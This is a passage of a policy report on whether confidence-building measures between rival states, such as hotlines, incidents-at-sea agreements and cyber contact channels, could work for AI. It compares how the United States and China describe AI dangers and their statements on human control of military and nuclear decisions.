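States could also share their test procedures, as the workshop suggested for military AI, and keep the results private, so that no state has to admit that a particular model failed. This works well for ordinary reliability tests. In tests for dangerous abilities, the procedure may be more sensitive than the results, because it can contain the techniques that draw out a model's best performance. In that case, it would be safer for a third party to run the test and announce only whether the model passed.

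Technical methods could reduce the need to trust the third party. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of secure environments in which testers can evaluate a model while keeping their test data private. They also mention research on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company might one day use these to prove a claim about its model without showing the model to anyone. Bucknall and colleagues consider most verification methods for AI immature for now.

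A much simpler protection is for a government to wait until the company has repaired a flaw before reporting it, so that nobody can exploit the report. The report would still be useful as a precedent, but would come too late to explain an incident already under way.

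## How such measures have fared between hostile states

Rival governments have used hotlines, notices and rules of conduct for more than sixty years, and the record offers evidence for both sceptics and supporters. American and Soviet naval officers kept meeting through the worst years of the early 1980s, but Indian and Chinese soldiers beat each other to death on a border covered by a confidence-building agreement between their governments. Learning from such episodes requires asking what the parties disagreed about and whether the measure itself made any difference.

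### Why a good record may prove little

States often adopt confidence-building measures when relations are already improving. If peace follows, the measure may have caused it, or the improving relations may have led to both.

Hotlines that have no effect can appear to prevent crises if rivals on improving terms are more likely to set them up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 pairs of rivals are on improving terms and each has a 10% chance of a serious crisis over the next decade, while another 50 pairs are on worsening terms and each has a 40% chance. If 40 of the improving pairs and 10 of the worsening pairs set up hotlines that have no effect, the pairs with hotlines can expect 4 + 4 = 8 crises and the pairs without them 1 + 16 = 17. Someone who compared only the two totals could wrongly conclude that hotlines cut the risk by about half.

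The bias can also run the other way. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline just after the Cuban Missile Crisis. If governments usually act after a scare, the pairs of states with hotlines will include some of the most dangerous rivalries. The scare may also have made leaders more careful, even without a hotline.

Statistical evidence on peacetime measures is thin, but the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna studied a related question in *Scraps of Paper?*, which examines ceasefires after wars between states. She found that peace lasted longer after stronger agreements, even after controlling for factors such as how decisive and how deadly the war had been. Joint commissions for settling disputes, demilitarised zones and peacekeepers all seemed to help. The commissions resemble the regular consultations in many CBMs, but demilitarised zones restrict armies far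 more than a hotline does. States that have just fought may also behave differently from rivals trying to avoid a first war.

Single cases can still be informative. If a measure keeps working after relations sour, the earlier thaw cannot explain why it still works. And when one side complains about a specific behaviour and the other changes it, the general political mood is a less convincing explanation.

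### The hotline in two Middle Eastern wars

The American-Soviet hotline carried its first substantive message on 5 June 1967, the day Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. It had carried 20 messages by the time the war ended on 10 June, according to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian. President Lyndon Johnson later told the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, that they had "managed to alleviate the situation" by using it. In *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, Simon and Simon (2017) checked this claim against the messages and could confirm it only in part.

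Neither Washington nor Moscow used the hotline in the three weeks before the 1967 war, when it might have done the most good. The Soviet Union had helped to start the crisis by passing Egypt a false report that Israeli troops were massing on the Syrian border. Kosygin's first message, sent the day the fighting began, expressed a general wish for peace but proposed no concrete Soviet step. Simon and Simon suspect that Moscow had drafted it before the war to gain time, partly because it mentioned fighting only between Israel and Egypt, when Syria and Jordan had been involved for hours. They concede that Moscow may not have known that Syria and Jordan had joined.

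Some later exchanges were much closer to what the hotline's designers had hoped for. The Soviet press was accusing American aircraft of taking part in the war, and American complaints through ordinary channels had achieved little. When Johnson complained on the hotline, telling Kosygin "you know where our carriers are", the Soviet government asked its naval crews in the Mediterranean, who had seen no American involvement. The accusation then disappeared from the Soviet press. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the enquiry, so American diplomats kept rebutting a charge that Moscow had dropped.

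On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. American aircraft were on their way to the ship, and without an explanation the Soviet Union or Egypt could have taken them for an intervention. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin, who had not heard about the attack. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten that the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting. The two leaders exchanged six messages in a little over three hours. The Americans made no counter-threat and told Moscow that Israel had accepted the ceasefire and did not intend to occupy Damascus. Simon and Simon credit the peaceful outcome mainly to this restraint. Israel had also taken the territory it wanted by then, and diplomats had worked out the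 ceasefire terms at the United Nations.

Both governments saw a direct clash as the greatest danger, and that shared fear also gave Kosygin's threat its force. The hotline's speed also created problems. A Soviet intelligence officer had been told to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would respond to a Soviet intervention, but the crisis had passed by the time they ate. If the morning's exchange had gone badly, Soviet leaders would have had to decide without his report.

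In October 1973 the two powers again backed opposite sides in a war between Israel and its neighbours, but they relied less on the hotline at the height of the crisis. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used it to protest against Israeli violations of a ceasefire. But he sent his most alarming message, *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, through his ambassador on the evening of 24 October. In it he threatened to act alone in the Middle East and demanded an "immediate and clear reply". That night the United States raised the alert level of its forces, including its nuclear forces. Richard Nixon's answer reached the Soviet Embassy at 5:40 the next morning, according to the Office of the Historian's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*, more than seven hours after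 Brezhnev's letter arrived. In 1967 Johnson had answered Kosygin's *Original hotline message* in about an hour.

Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that he had wanted to reject the proposal in a way that would shock the Soviets. A quick, reassuring message would have defeated that purpose. *Stumbling Toward Armageddon* (Radchenko 2018) argues from newly declassified documents that the confrontation came from bad crisis management, not from a Soviet attempt to undermine American influence. If so, the two governments came close to a war neither wanted even though they had a working hotline.

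### Rules for ships and aircraft

In May 1968, after years of harassment between American and Soviet crews at sea, a Soviet bomber made several close passes over an American aircraft carrier and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its entire crew. The United States had proposed talks earlier that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* reports that naval staffs negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement in only two nine-day sessions because they kept to practical questions. They left out encounters between submarines at American insistence.

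The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and barred them from simulating attacks, firing objects towards passing ships or obstructing carriers launching aircraft. Each navy took its complaints directly to the other's attaché rather than through diplomats, and delegations met every year to review these complaints.

Reported incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years of their 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, according to Pedrozo (2012) in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, adds that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war without a serious incident, which he credits partly to the agreement.

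The figures need some caution because Pedrozo takes the count from an earlier article and does not say what qualified as an incident. The agreement was also part of a broader thaw, which may itself help explain the fall. The two governments signed it at the Moscow summit of May 1972, a day before the ABM Treaty, and an article from the U.S. Naval Institute credits Johnson's administration with starting the work that led to it under Nixon. New international rules for preventing collisions are a weaker explanation, since they did not take effect until 1977, although the agreement required both navies to follow the rules of the road.

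The years after détente are better evidence of how the Incidents at Sea Agreement worked between hostile states. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement eight times around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the US Navy considered postponing that year's review in protest. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans went to Moscow for the review in May but declined the lavish entertainment outside the capital. Their hosts were rather hurt and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

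In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when the Americans complained at a review about a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped". He added that after Soviet complaints, the Americans had changed how they flew alongside Soviet bombers. That September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and the Soviet Navy then harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and the American admiral commanding in the Pacific recalled that the harassment ended. Better relations cannot explain why it ended, because relations between the two governments were about as bad as they had been in twenty years.

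Some of the trust between the officers came from a lie. At the first review, in 1973, an airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that the American admiral, John Weinel, told his Soviet counterpart that the Americans had not finished searching it. Weinel could not later explain why he said this. The Soviet admiral spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was, presumably because he expected the Americans to spy on him and liked being told so. Weinel had actually ordered his delegation to show no interest in secrets. He had also told them that both navies could see the foolishness of "games of chicken", which is a shared belief about risk, though a very narrow one.

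The two sides had different ideas of what the agreement was for. An American delegate recalled that his side saw it as technical, whereas the Soviet Navy valued the prestige of dealing directly with the US Navy, which no other Soviet service could do. That prestige gave Soviet officers a reason to protect the agreement when relations worsened.

The agreement worked less well where the two governments disagreed about the law. It covered the high seas, but not waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships that were asserting a right of passage near the Crimean coast. According to McKinney's review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea* (2019), a Soviet admiral complained at that summer's meeting to review the agreement that such operations were needlessly provocative, and the American delegate agreed and recommended backing off. The following year the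 Soviet Union acknowledged the right of passage, and the United States stopped these operations there.

McKinney also points out that Winkler's history uses almost no Russian sources. Nearly everything known about why Soviet officers changed their behaviour therefore comes from Americans who thought the agreement had worked. The changes themselves are less doubtful, since American crews could see whether the harassment continued.

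### From Helsinki to Vienna and back

The European measures were weak at first. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 asked states to give 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops. The two sides signed it for different reasons. The Soviet Union mainly wanted the conference to confirm Europe's post-war borders, while Western governments wanted commitments on human rights.

At Stockholm in 1986, states lowered the threshold for announcing military exercises to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, doubled the notice to 42 days and accepted inspections that they could not refuse. The Soviet Union had long dismissed inspection as espionage but changed its position under Gorbachev. Stockholm is a clear case of the selection problem because the same change of leadership can explain both the stricter measures and the calmer years that followed.

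The Vienna Document of 1990 and its later editions did not require advance notice of exercises that came as a surprise to the troops themselves. As relations worsened, Russia used that exemption for very large exercises, including one with about 150,000 troops in February 2014, as its forces were moving to seize Crimea. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their joint Zapad exercise, just under the 13,000 at which they would have had to invite observers. NATO governments suspected that the real number was far higher.

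The Document also let a state ask another to explain unusual military activity. Ukraine did this in April 2021 and again in February 2022, when Russian forces had gathered around its borders. Russia did not attend the meetings Ukraine requested. It invaded on 24 February, and in 2023 it stopped sending its yearly military data.

Advance notice of military exercises could not have prevented Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because the war did not start from Ukraine misreading an innocent exercise. Russia's refusal to explain itself was still some evidence of its intentions, though other governments had already learned most of what they needed to know from satellites. Russia also followed the wording of several rules while defeating their purpose. A government preparing a military operation could use an exemption written for routine readiness tests.

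### India's agreements with Pakistan and China

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every 1 January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack those sites. The exchanges continued through the Kargil war of 1999, the mobilisation of 2001 and 2002, and the attack on Mumbai in 2008. They exchanged lists again in January 2026, less than eight months after four days of air and missile strikes on each other's territory.

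Few CBMs have lasted longer between governments this hostile. Two features probably help. A strike on a reactor could spread radiation across the border, and possibly back over the attacker, so neither side has to persuade the other of the danger. Each government also decides what to put on its own list, so it can leave out whatever it most wants to hide. Because each side can leave sites out, the exchange is weak evidence of trust between them. It also doesn't show that the agreement has prevented an attack, since both sides have strong reasons of their own not to bomb a reactor.

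The hotline between India's and Pakistan's directors of military operations has a more mixed record. India's director said that after India's first strikes on 7 May 2025, he tried to reach his counterpart to explain that the strikes were aimed at militants, but that Pakistan rebuffed him and promised a severe response. On 10 May, the Pakistani director called, and the two officers agreed to stop firing that afternoon. Donald Trump said that American mediation had ended the fighting, which India denied. The call settled when and how the firing would stop, but it probably wasn't why the two governments stopped, since each could by then tell its public that it had hit back.

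An accident three years earlier was closer to what hotlines are supposed to handle. On 9 March 2022, India mistakenly fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. India did not publicly admit the accident until two days later, after Pakistan's military had announced the intrusion, and Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. A 2005 agreement required the two countries to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but it did not cover the accidental launch of a cruise missile. Pakistan did not retaliate, but it had to make that decision without the explanation India could have given over the existing hotline, even though India had nothing to gain from the misunderstanding.

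India's 1996 agreement with China bars both armies from opening fire within two kilometres of the Line of Actual Control, the de facto border. It also limits large exercises nearby and provides for meetings between local commanders. But the two governments had never agreed on where the line was. They made some of the agreement's provisions depend on settling this, and began to exchange maps. They completed the exchange for the middle section around 2000, but their maps of the western section differed so much that the process stopped by 2003. The exchange also gave each side a reason to exaggerate its claim, because any compromise would start from the line it had drawn.

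On the night of 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese troops fought in the Galwan valley with clubs and stones. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths among its own. These were the first combat deaths on that border in 45 years.

India's foreign minister said afterwards that the Indian soldiers had carried guns but, because of the agreements, had not used them. If he was right, the rule against shooting held during the deadliest clash in decades and may have kept it from becoming a firefight. Both armies also had other reasons not to shoot, including the risk of a war between nuclear powers. The rest of the agreement did little to stop the confrontation, because both armies' troops believed they were on their own side of the line. Three months later, soldiers fired warning shots, and each government blamed the other for breaking the rule.

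### The US-China maritime talks

American and Chinese officials had the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as a precedent when they negotiated the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which they signed in January 1998. The Americans did not want to call it an "incidents at sea" agreement because they associated the name with the Cold War. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, the negotiators kept many of the 1972 provisions, including the yearly meetings, but left out the system of signals that the American and Soviet navies had developed to tell each other what their ships were about to do.

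Three years later, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. The two militaries did not discuss the collision under the agreement until more than five months later. In March 2009, Chinese vessels tried to snag the cable that the USNS Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of the ship, forcing it to make an emergency stop. Two months later, Chinese fishing boats came within ninety feet of another American surveillance ship.

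Pedrozo, who had worked at the Pentagon during the negotiations, argued that even a full copy of the 1972 agreement would not have helped. The United States and the Soviet Union both had global navies and wanted the right to sail anywhere, but the United States and China disagree about what the law of the sea allows. Washington says that it may conduct military surveys in the zone up to 200 nautical miles off China's coast, and Beijing says that such surveys threaten its security. Most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 also came from Chinese fisheries and maritime agencies, which an agreement between navies would not have covered. Pedrozo also opposed a Soviet-style agreement because he thought its prestige, which had led Soviet officers to protect theirs, might win China's navy a larger budget.

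He identifies a real difference, but his argument goes slightly too far, because American and Soviet officers also disagreed about the law in the Black Sea, and their agreement survived the rammings there. A common reading of the law may be necessary in the waters where ships meet, but not for the talks to continue.

In 2014 the United States and China agreed rules of behaviour for encounters at sea, and they later extended them to aircraft. The rules did not prevent another period of dangerous encounters. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the whole previous decade. China also halted the maritime talks after Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. American officials said that dangerous intercepts dropped sharply after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The maritime talks resumed only in April 2024, so they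 cannot have started the improvement. It seems more likely that Xi, or someone close to him, decided to stop the intercepts and restart the talks.

By November 2026 the meetings had become fairly regular. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the two militaries met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November, where they reviewed a year of encounters under the 2014 rules and set topics for 2027. A separate working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington in early November. The Shanghai meeting took place in the same week that Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and the Chinese navy said it was meant to carry out what the two leaders had agreed. American and Soviet officers kept holding their reviews in 1980 after relations had worsened, but the Chinese and American talks did not continue through the tensions of 2022. Regular meetings in a friendlier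 year do not show that the talks would now continue if relations worsened again.

### Cyber measures

Cyber operations resemble AI incidents more closely than ship collisions do. A government can rarely tell who is behind an intrusion or whether the damage was intended, and companies own much of the technology.

The parties could not agree on a name for the subject. American and European officials use "cybersecurity" to mean the protection of networks and data. Russia and China prefer "information security", which also covers content that a government considers a threat to its stability, and this can include a foreign news site.

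Even so, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include Russia and the United States, adopted eleven voluntary cyber measures in 2013 and five more in 2016. Members name contact points, share their views of threats and consult each other about incidents. One measure addresses the dispute over terms. Because the members had no agreed vocabulary, each would submit a list of its own terms with definitions. An official reading a Russian message could then look up what Moscow meant by a word without accepting the definition.

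The nuclear risk reduction centres in the United States and Russia had exchanged notices about missiles since the late 1980s, and in 2013 the two countries agreed to use them for serious cyber incidents as well. On 31 October 2016, a week before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used this channel to warn Russia against interfering in the vote. Barack Obama later said that the United States had seen no further tampering with the election process after he raised the matter with Vladimir Putin that September.

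It is hard to tell whether the October message had any effect. Russia may never have planned to alter votes, or may already have achieved what it wanted, since stolen emails from the Democratic campaign continued to appear until the eve of the election. The channel let Washington deliver a warning that Moscow could not mistake for routine diplomacy. But the message accused Russia of a deliberate act, which Russia denied and American intelligence agencies were confident it had committed, so the dispute over the emails was not a misunderstanding.

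The United Nations opened a global directory of cyber contacts in May 2024, and more than a hundred states have joined. Joining requires little more than naming a diplomat and a technical official whom other governments can reach. States that disagree deeply about information security approved the directory by consensus, partly because sharing contact details does not commit them to a definition of the term. The directory is too new, and too little of its use is public, for anyone to say whether it has calmed a crisis.

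### What the parties shared

None of these measures depended on shared political values, except perhaps in Europe for some years around 1990. The other two conditions varied more. In the table, "risk beliefs" means beliefs about the danger that each measure addressed.

| Measure | Political values | Risk beliefs | Trust in the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-Soviet hotline | Not shared | Shared about nuclear war | Enough to use it, though not always |
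| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Not shared | Shared about collisions | Grew through the yearly reviews |
| Helsinki to Vienna | Closer around 1990, then further apart | Partly shared | Grew after 1986, gone by 2022 |
| India-Pakistan nuclear lists | Not shared | Shared about strikes on reactors | Little needed |
| India-China border agreement | Not shared | Shared about gunfire, not about patrols | Badly damaged in 2020 |
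| US-China maritime talks | Not shared | Disputed: reckless intercepts or American patrols | Weak |
| Cyber contacts and channels | Not shared | Disputed: networks or content | Low, and little needed |

Measures usually lasted longer or worked better when the parties agreed about a narrow danger. This pattern supports the view that shared beliefs about risk must come first more strongly than the refused call of 2023 does. But agreement was not enough in 1973, when both governments feared nuclear war and still sent their most important messages by a slower route. The cyber contacts also show that states can adopt a measure without such agreement.

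How much each side must give up may explain part of the same pattern. A captain who keeps his distance gives up almost nothing, and the same is true of a government that lists reactors its rival already knows about. To settle the dispute over surveillance near China's coast, however, either China would have to tolerate it or the United States would have to give it up. There are too few cases to separate the effect of agreeing about a danger from the effect of having to give up very little.

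## Whether governments see the same dangers in AI

Confidence-building measures may last longer when rivals agree about a narrow danger, so it matters how far the United States and China agree about AI. Their official texts name many of the same dangers. They agree most about the dangers of machines deciding to use nuclear weapons and terrorists using AI to build weapons, and least about threats to political order at home. But neither government has published an estimate of how likely any of these dangers is. Such an estimate would be better evidence of a government's willingness to join a measure than a list of its worries.

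### What the two governments have written

China set out its view of military AI in a 2021 position paper for the UN talks on conventional weapons. A Chinese national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. In July 2025, the Trump administration released America's AI Action Plan, and three days later China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which is mostly about development and international cooperation. The Pentagon issued an AI strategy in January 2026.

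| Danger | Chinese texts | American texts |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | A future risk in the safety framework, and a regular theme of Xi Jinping's speeches | Research on controlling AI in the Action Plan, mainly so that armed forces can rely on it |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Automated attacks among the framework's risks | A near-term national security risk in the Action Plan |
| Biological weapons | Spread of knowledge about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | The same weapons, with a call to screen customers who order synthetic DNA |
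| AI in nuclear command | Human control over use, in a 2024 statement with the United States | A human "in the loop" as stated policy since 2022, and the same 2024 statement |
| Military miscalculation | A central worry of the 2021 paper | A 2023 directive against unintended attacks by autonomous weapons, and a 2026 strategy that stresses speed |
| Threats to political order | Disinformation and interference in a country's internal affairs | Removal of "misinformation" from federal risk guidance, and checks on Chinese models for Communist Party talking points |

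The Chinese texts are more explicit about losing control of AI. Donald Trump has dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, though in Shenzhen in November 2026 he called the technology "almost completely good" and added that "we have to watch it". Other American public figures disagree with him, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who wants to pause advanced AI development "with urgency", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The president, the opposition and the companies would each give a Chinese official a different answer about this danger.

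It is also hard to know what Chinese leaders mean by control. The safety framework is guidance without penalties, and a government that expects chatbots to follow its political line may want to control AI for reasons unrelated to the risk of AI escaping human oversight. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and English versions of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen translate it differently. In Global Times' version of the official account, he spoke of guarding against AI's "safety risks", while Rediff (2026) quotes Xinhua, the state news agency, for "security risks". An English reader can't tell whether Xi meant accidents or attacks, and he may not have intended to distinguish between them.

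The American and Chinese governments agree that cyberattacks are a danger, but each blames the other for them. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC in November that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". But four months earlier, agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. An official who thinks all such attacks start in China will expect to receive apologies through an incident channel, not to send them. Chinese officials could make the same mistake about the United States, which they have long described as the world's main source of hacking.

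Rival governments can agree more easily on biological misuse because neither is the likely culprit. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) include weapons-related misuse, cyber threats and reliability failures among the technical risks that both countries face. They would limit talks to such risks and exclude export controls and access to American models.

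Both governments seem to recognise the danger of military miscalculation, which their own armed forces are helping to create. China's 2021 paper, in a passage that Lonergan quotes, predicted that military AI would undermine "strategic mutual trust" and the global strategic balance. It also urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, which was plainly aimed at Washington. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy told American forces to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. Yet Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army also wants AI to make its decisions faster than an adversary can. Liao thinks there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. If he is right, officials in both countries may share a general unease without having the same event in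 mind.

The disagreement over political order is different because it follows from political values. Chinese regulators treat some AI-generated speech as a threat to the state and require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". American officials would consider much of the same speech legitimate and object instead to models that repeat the Communist Party's positions. Better data about how models behave would not settle this, because the two governments could agree on exactly what a chatbot said about the 1989 Tiananmen protests and still disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

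### The statements on human control

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the most exact joint statement in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the same commitment, according to MLex's *China, US emphasize AI cooperation in Lima meeting* (2024).

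The two governments gave different prominence to the promise not to let machines launch missiles. Lowy Institute's *Reading between lines Xi Biden's last meeting* points out that the Chinese government put it in the last sentence of the main body of its account, and cites earlier reports that Washington had been pushing a reluctant Beijing to agree. Chinese leaders may have opposed letting machines launch missiles and still been reluctant, because they thought the promise too obvious to need making or disliked giving an American president a success in his last weeks in office.

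The commitment is also narrower than American policy. Since 2022 the United States has promised human involvement both in nuclear decisions and in the steps that inform them. If an AI early-warning system falsely reported an attack, and a president with ten minutes to decide believed it and ordered a launch, nobody would have broken the Lima commitment, because a human made the decision. Yet this scenario is much closer to the accident that experts fear than a computer firing on its own.

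When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a dialogue and a communication channel but described their purpose differently. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The day after the fact sheet was published, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also reported a dialogue and a channel, but for "artificial intelligence". Beijing therefore confirmed the channel in its own words, although the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting had mentioned only dialogue.

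The rest of the Chinese account, including its calls to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, has no American counterpart. Global Times' *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) reports that Xi also wanted the two countries to combine their strengths "rather than guarding against each other". The American list of results, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), does not mention this. It does say that the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua did not use "super intelligence" in its own report.

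On the morning of the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Zee News' *US and China must ensure AI develops under 'human control'* (2026). Xi's public remarks that day were less settled, and The Business Times' *'Under human control'* took them as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries. Trump's claim is consistent with Xi's remarks if Xi supports human control as a principle but opposes any particular rule that would enforce it, and nothing Xi said in Washington rules that out.

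Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, in the interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent described an agreement on military AI in three ways:

- "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes."
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
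- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are different promises. Many warships carry a gun that can detect, track and shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for a sailor, who would be too slow. Bessent's first sentence, taken literally, would forbid that. The second would probably allow it, since one shot in self-defence is hardly a major action. The third covers only the start of an operation, so a commander could approve an attack and then let a thousand drones choose their own targets. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because an officer who approves everything a machine recommends is still involved.

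China's account is broader than Bessent's but vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That would cover a civilian AI agent operating out of control on the internet, which Bessent's version would not, but the article's passage on AI does not mention armed forces. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described, so the only public evidence for it is what American officials have said.

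Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Eight weeks earlier, he had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. He may have changed his mind or described the same position to a different audience.

Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a separate meeting about nuclear weapons. In a statement the White House released, the three leaders restated the principle that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one, and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* mentions no commitment on AI among the results, although the statement would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima sentence. Russia had opposed similar language before, so its presence may explain the omission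 better than a change of mind in Beijing or Washington would.

### What a signature shows

Governments have had several chances since 2023 to sign general statements about AI risk. At a British summit in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. No other text commits the United States and China so clearly to the same description of the danger. However, the Biden administration signed it, and its successor has shown little attachment to it.

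Agreement on military AI has been harder to reach. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI properly, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Nearly sixty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, most of them American allies and partners, but China, Russia and India had not.

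The REAIM summits on military AI began in The Hague in 2023, where China and the United States both supported the call to action. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, about sixty states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that included human control over nuclear weapons, but China declined to endorse it. Two months later in Lima, Xi joined Biden in affirming nearly the same principle on nuclear weapons.

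China's refusal to sign in Seoul therefore cannot have meant that its leaders saw no danger in letting machines make nuclear decisions. They may have objected to another part of the text, or to joining a document that American allies had drafted. China also gained more from a promise made directly to Washington, which presented it as an equal of the United States, than it would have from being one of sixty signatories in Seoul.

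At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. China again did not sign, and neither did the United States, which had signed in Seoul. Military AI had not become safer since then, but the American government had changed. Some of its officials may sincerely believe the danger is smaller than their predecessors thought. They also distrust international AI governance in general, and told the UN in 2025 that they rejected any attempt at central control. Either view could explain the refusal to sign. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had also made some other governments hesitate, a reason that has little to do with how they view AI.

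A government may even refuse to sign a text because it does too little about a danger. Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, partly because officials thought it did not deal adequately with national security. The United States also declined, after its vice president, JD Vance, had warned in Paris against excessive regulation. China signed. Signatures are therefore an unreliable measure of concern, since they would suggest that China worried about AI more than Britain, which had organised the Bletchley summit.

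Votes at the United Nations are also an imperfect guide to whether governments see the same dangers. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution, which the Lima readout mentions as an achievement, but neither text dealt with military uses or committed its supporters to much. That December the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI from the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States and China voted for it, and only Russia and North Korea voted against. A year later the United States and Russia both voted against a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. American policy already kept humans in charge of such systems, so the American vote is better explained by reluctance to have the Assembly discuss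 the country's nuclear forces than by disagreement about the danger.

Russia is the most consistent objector. Its diplomats have argued that existing international law is enough and that the UN talks on conventional weapons are the right place for the subject. Those talks work by consensus, so Russia can block any result there. Its preference for them is good evidence that it does not want new rules, but Russian officers may still worry that their own systems will fail.

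A signature is somewhat more informative when it strains a government's relations with its friends, as the Lima statement may have strained China's relations with Russia. Governments give up nothing by signing most of these texts. A rival can learn from them which words a government will accept, which helps when drafting an incident form, but officials need better evidence to judge whether the other side would take a warning seriously.

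### What surveys can add

The 2023 workshop asked for research on how policymakers perceive the risks of foundation models. Nobody appears to have published a survey asking serving American and Chinese officials the same questions about AI risk. Researchers have questioned American military officers about their trust in AI-enabled weapons, but there is no comparable public work on Chinese officers, and the People's Liberation Army seems very unlikely to permit it. To learn how Chinese officials see these risks, outsiders still rely on official texts and scholars' reports of conversations in Track 2 meetings. People who attend those meetings are probably more interested in cooperation than their colleagues at home.

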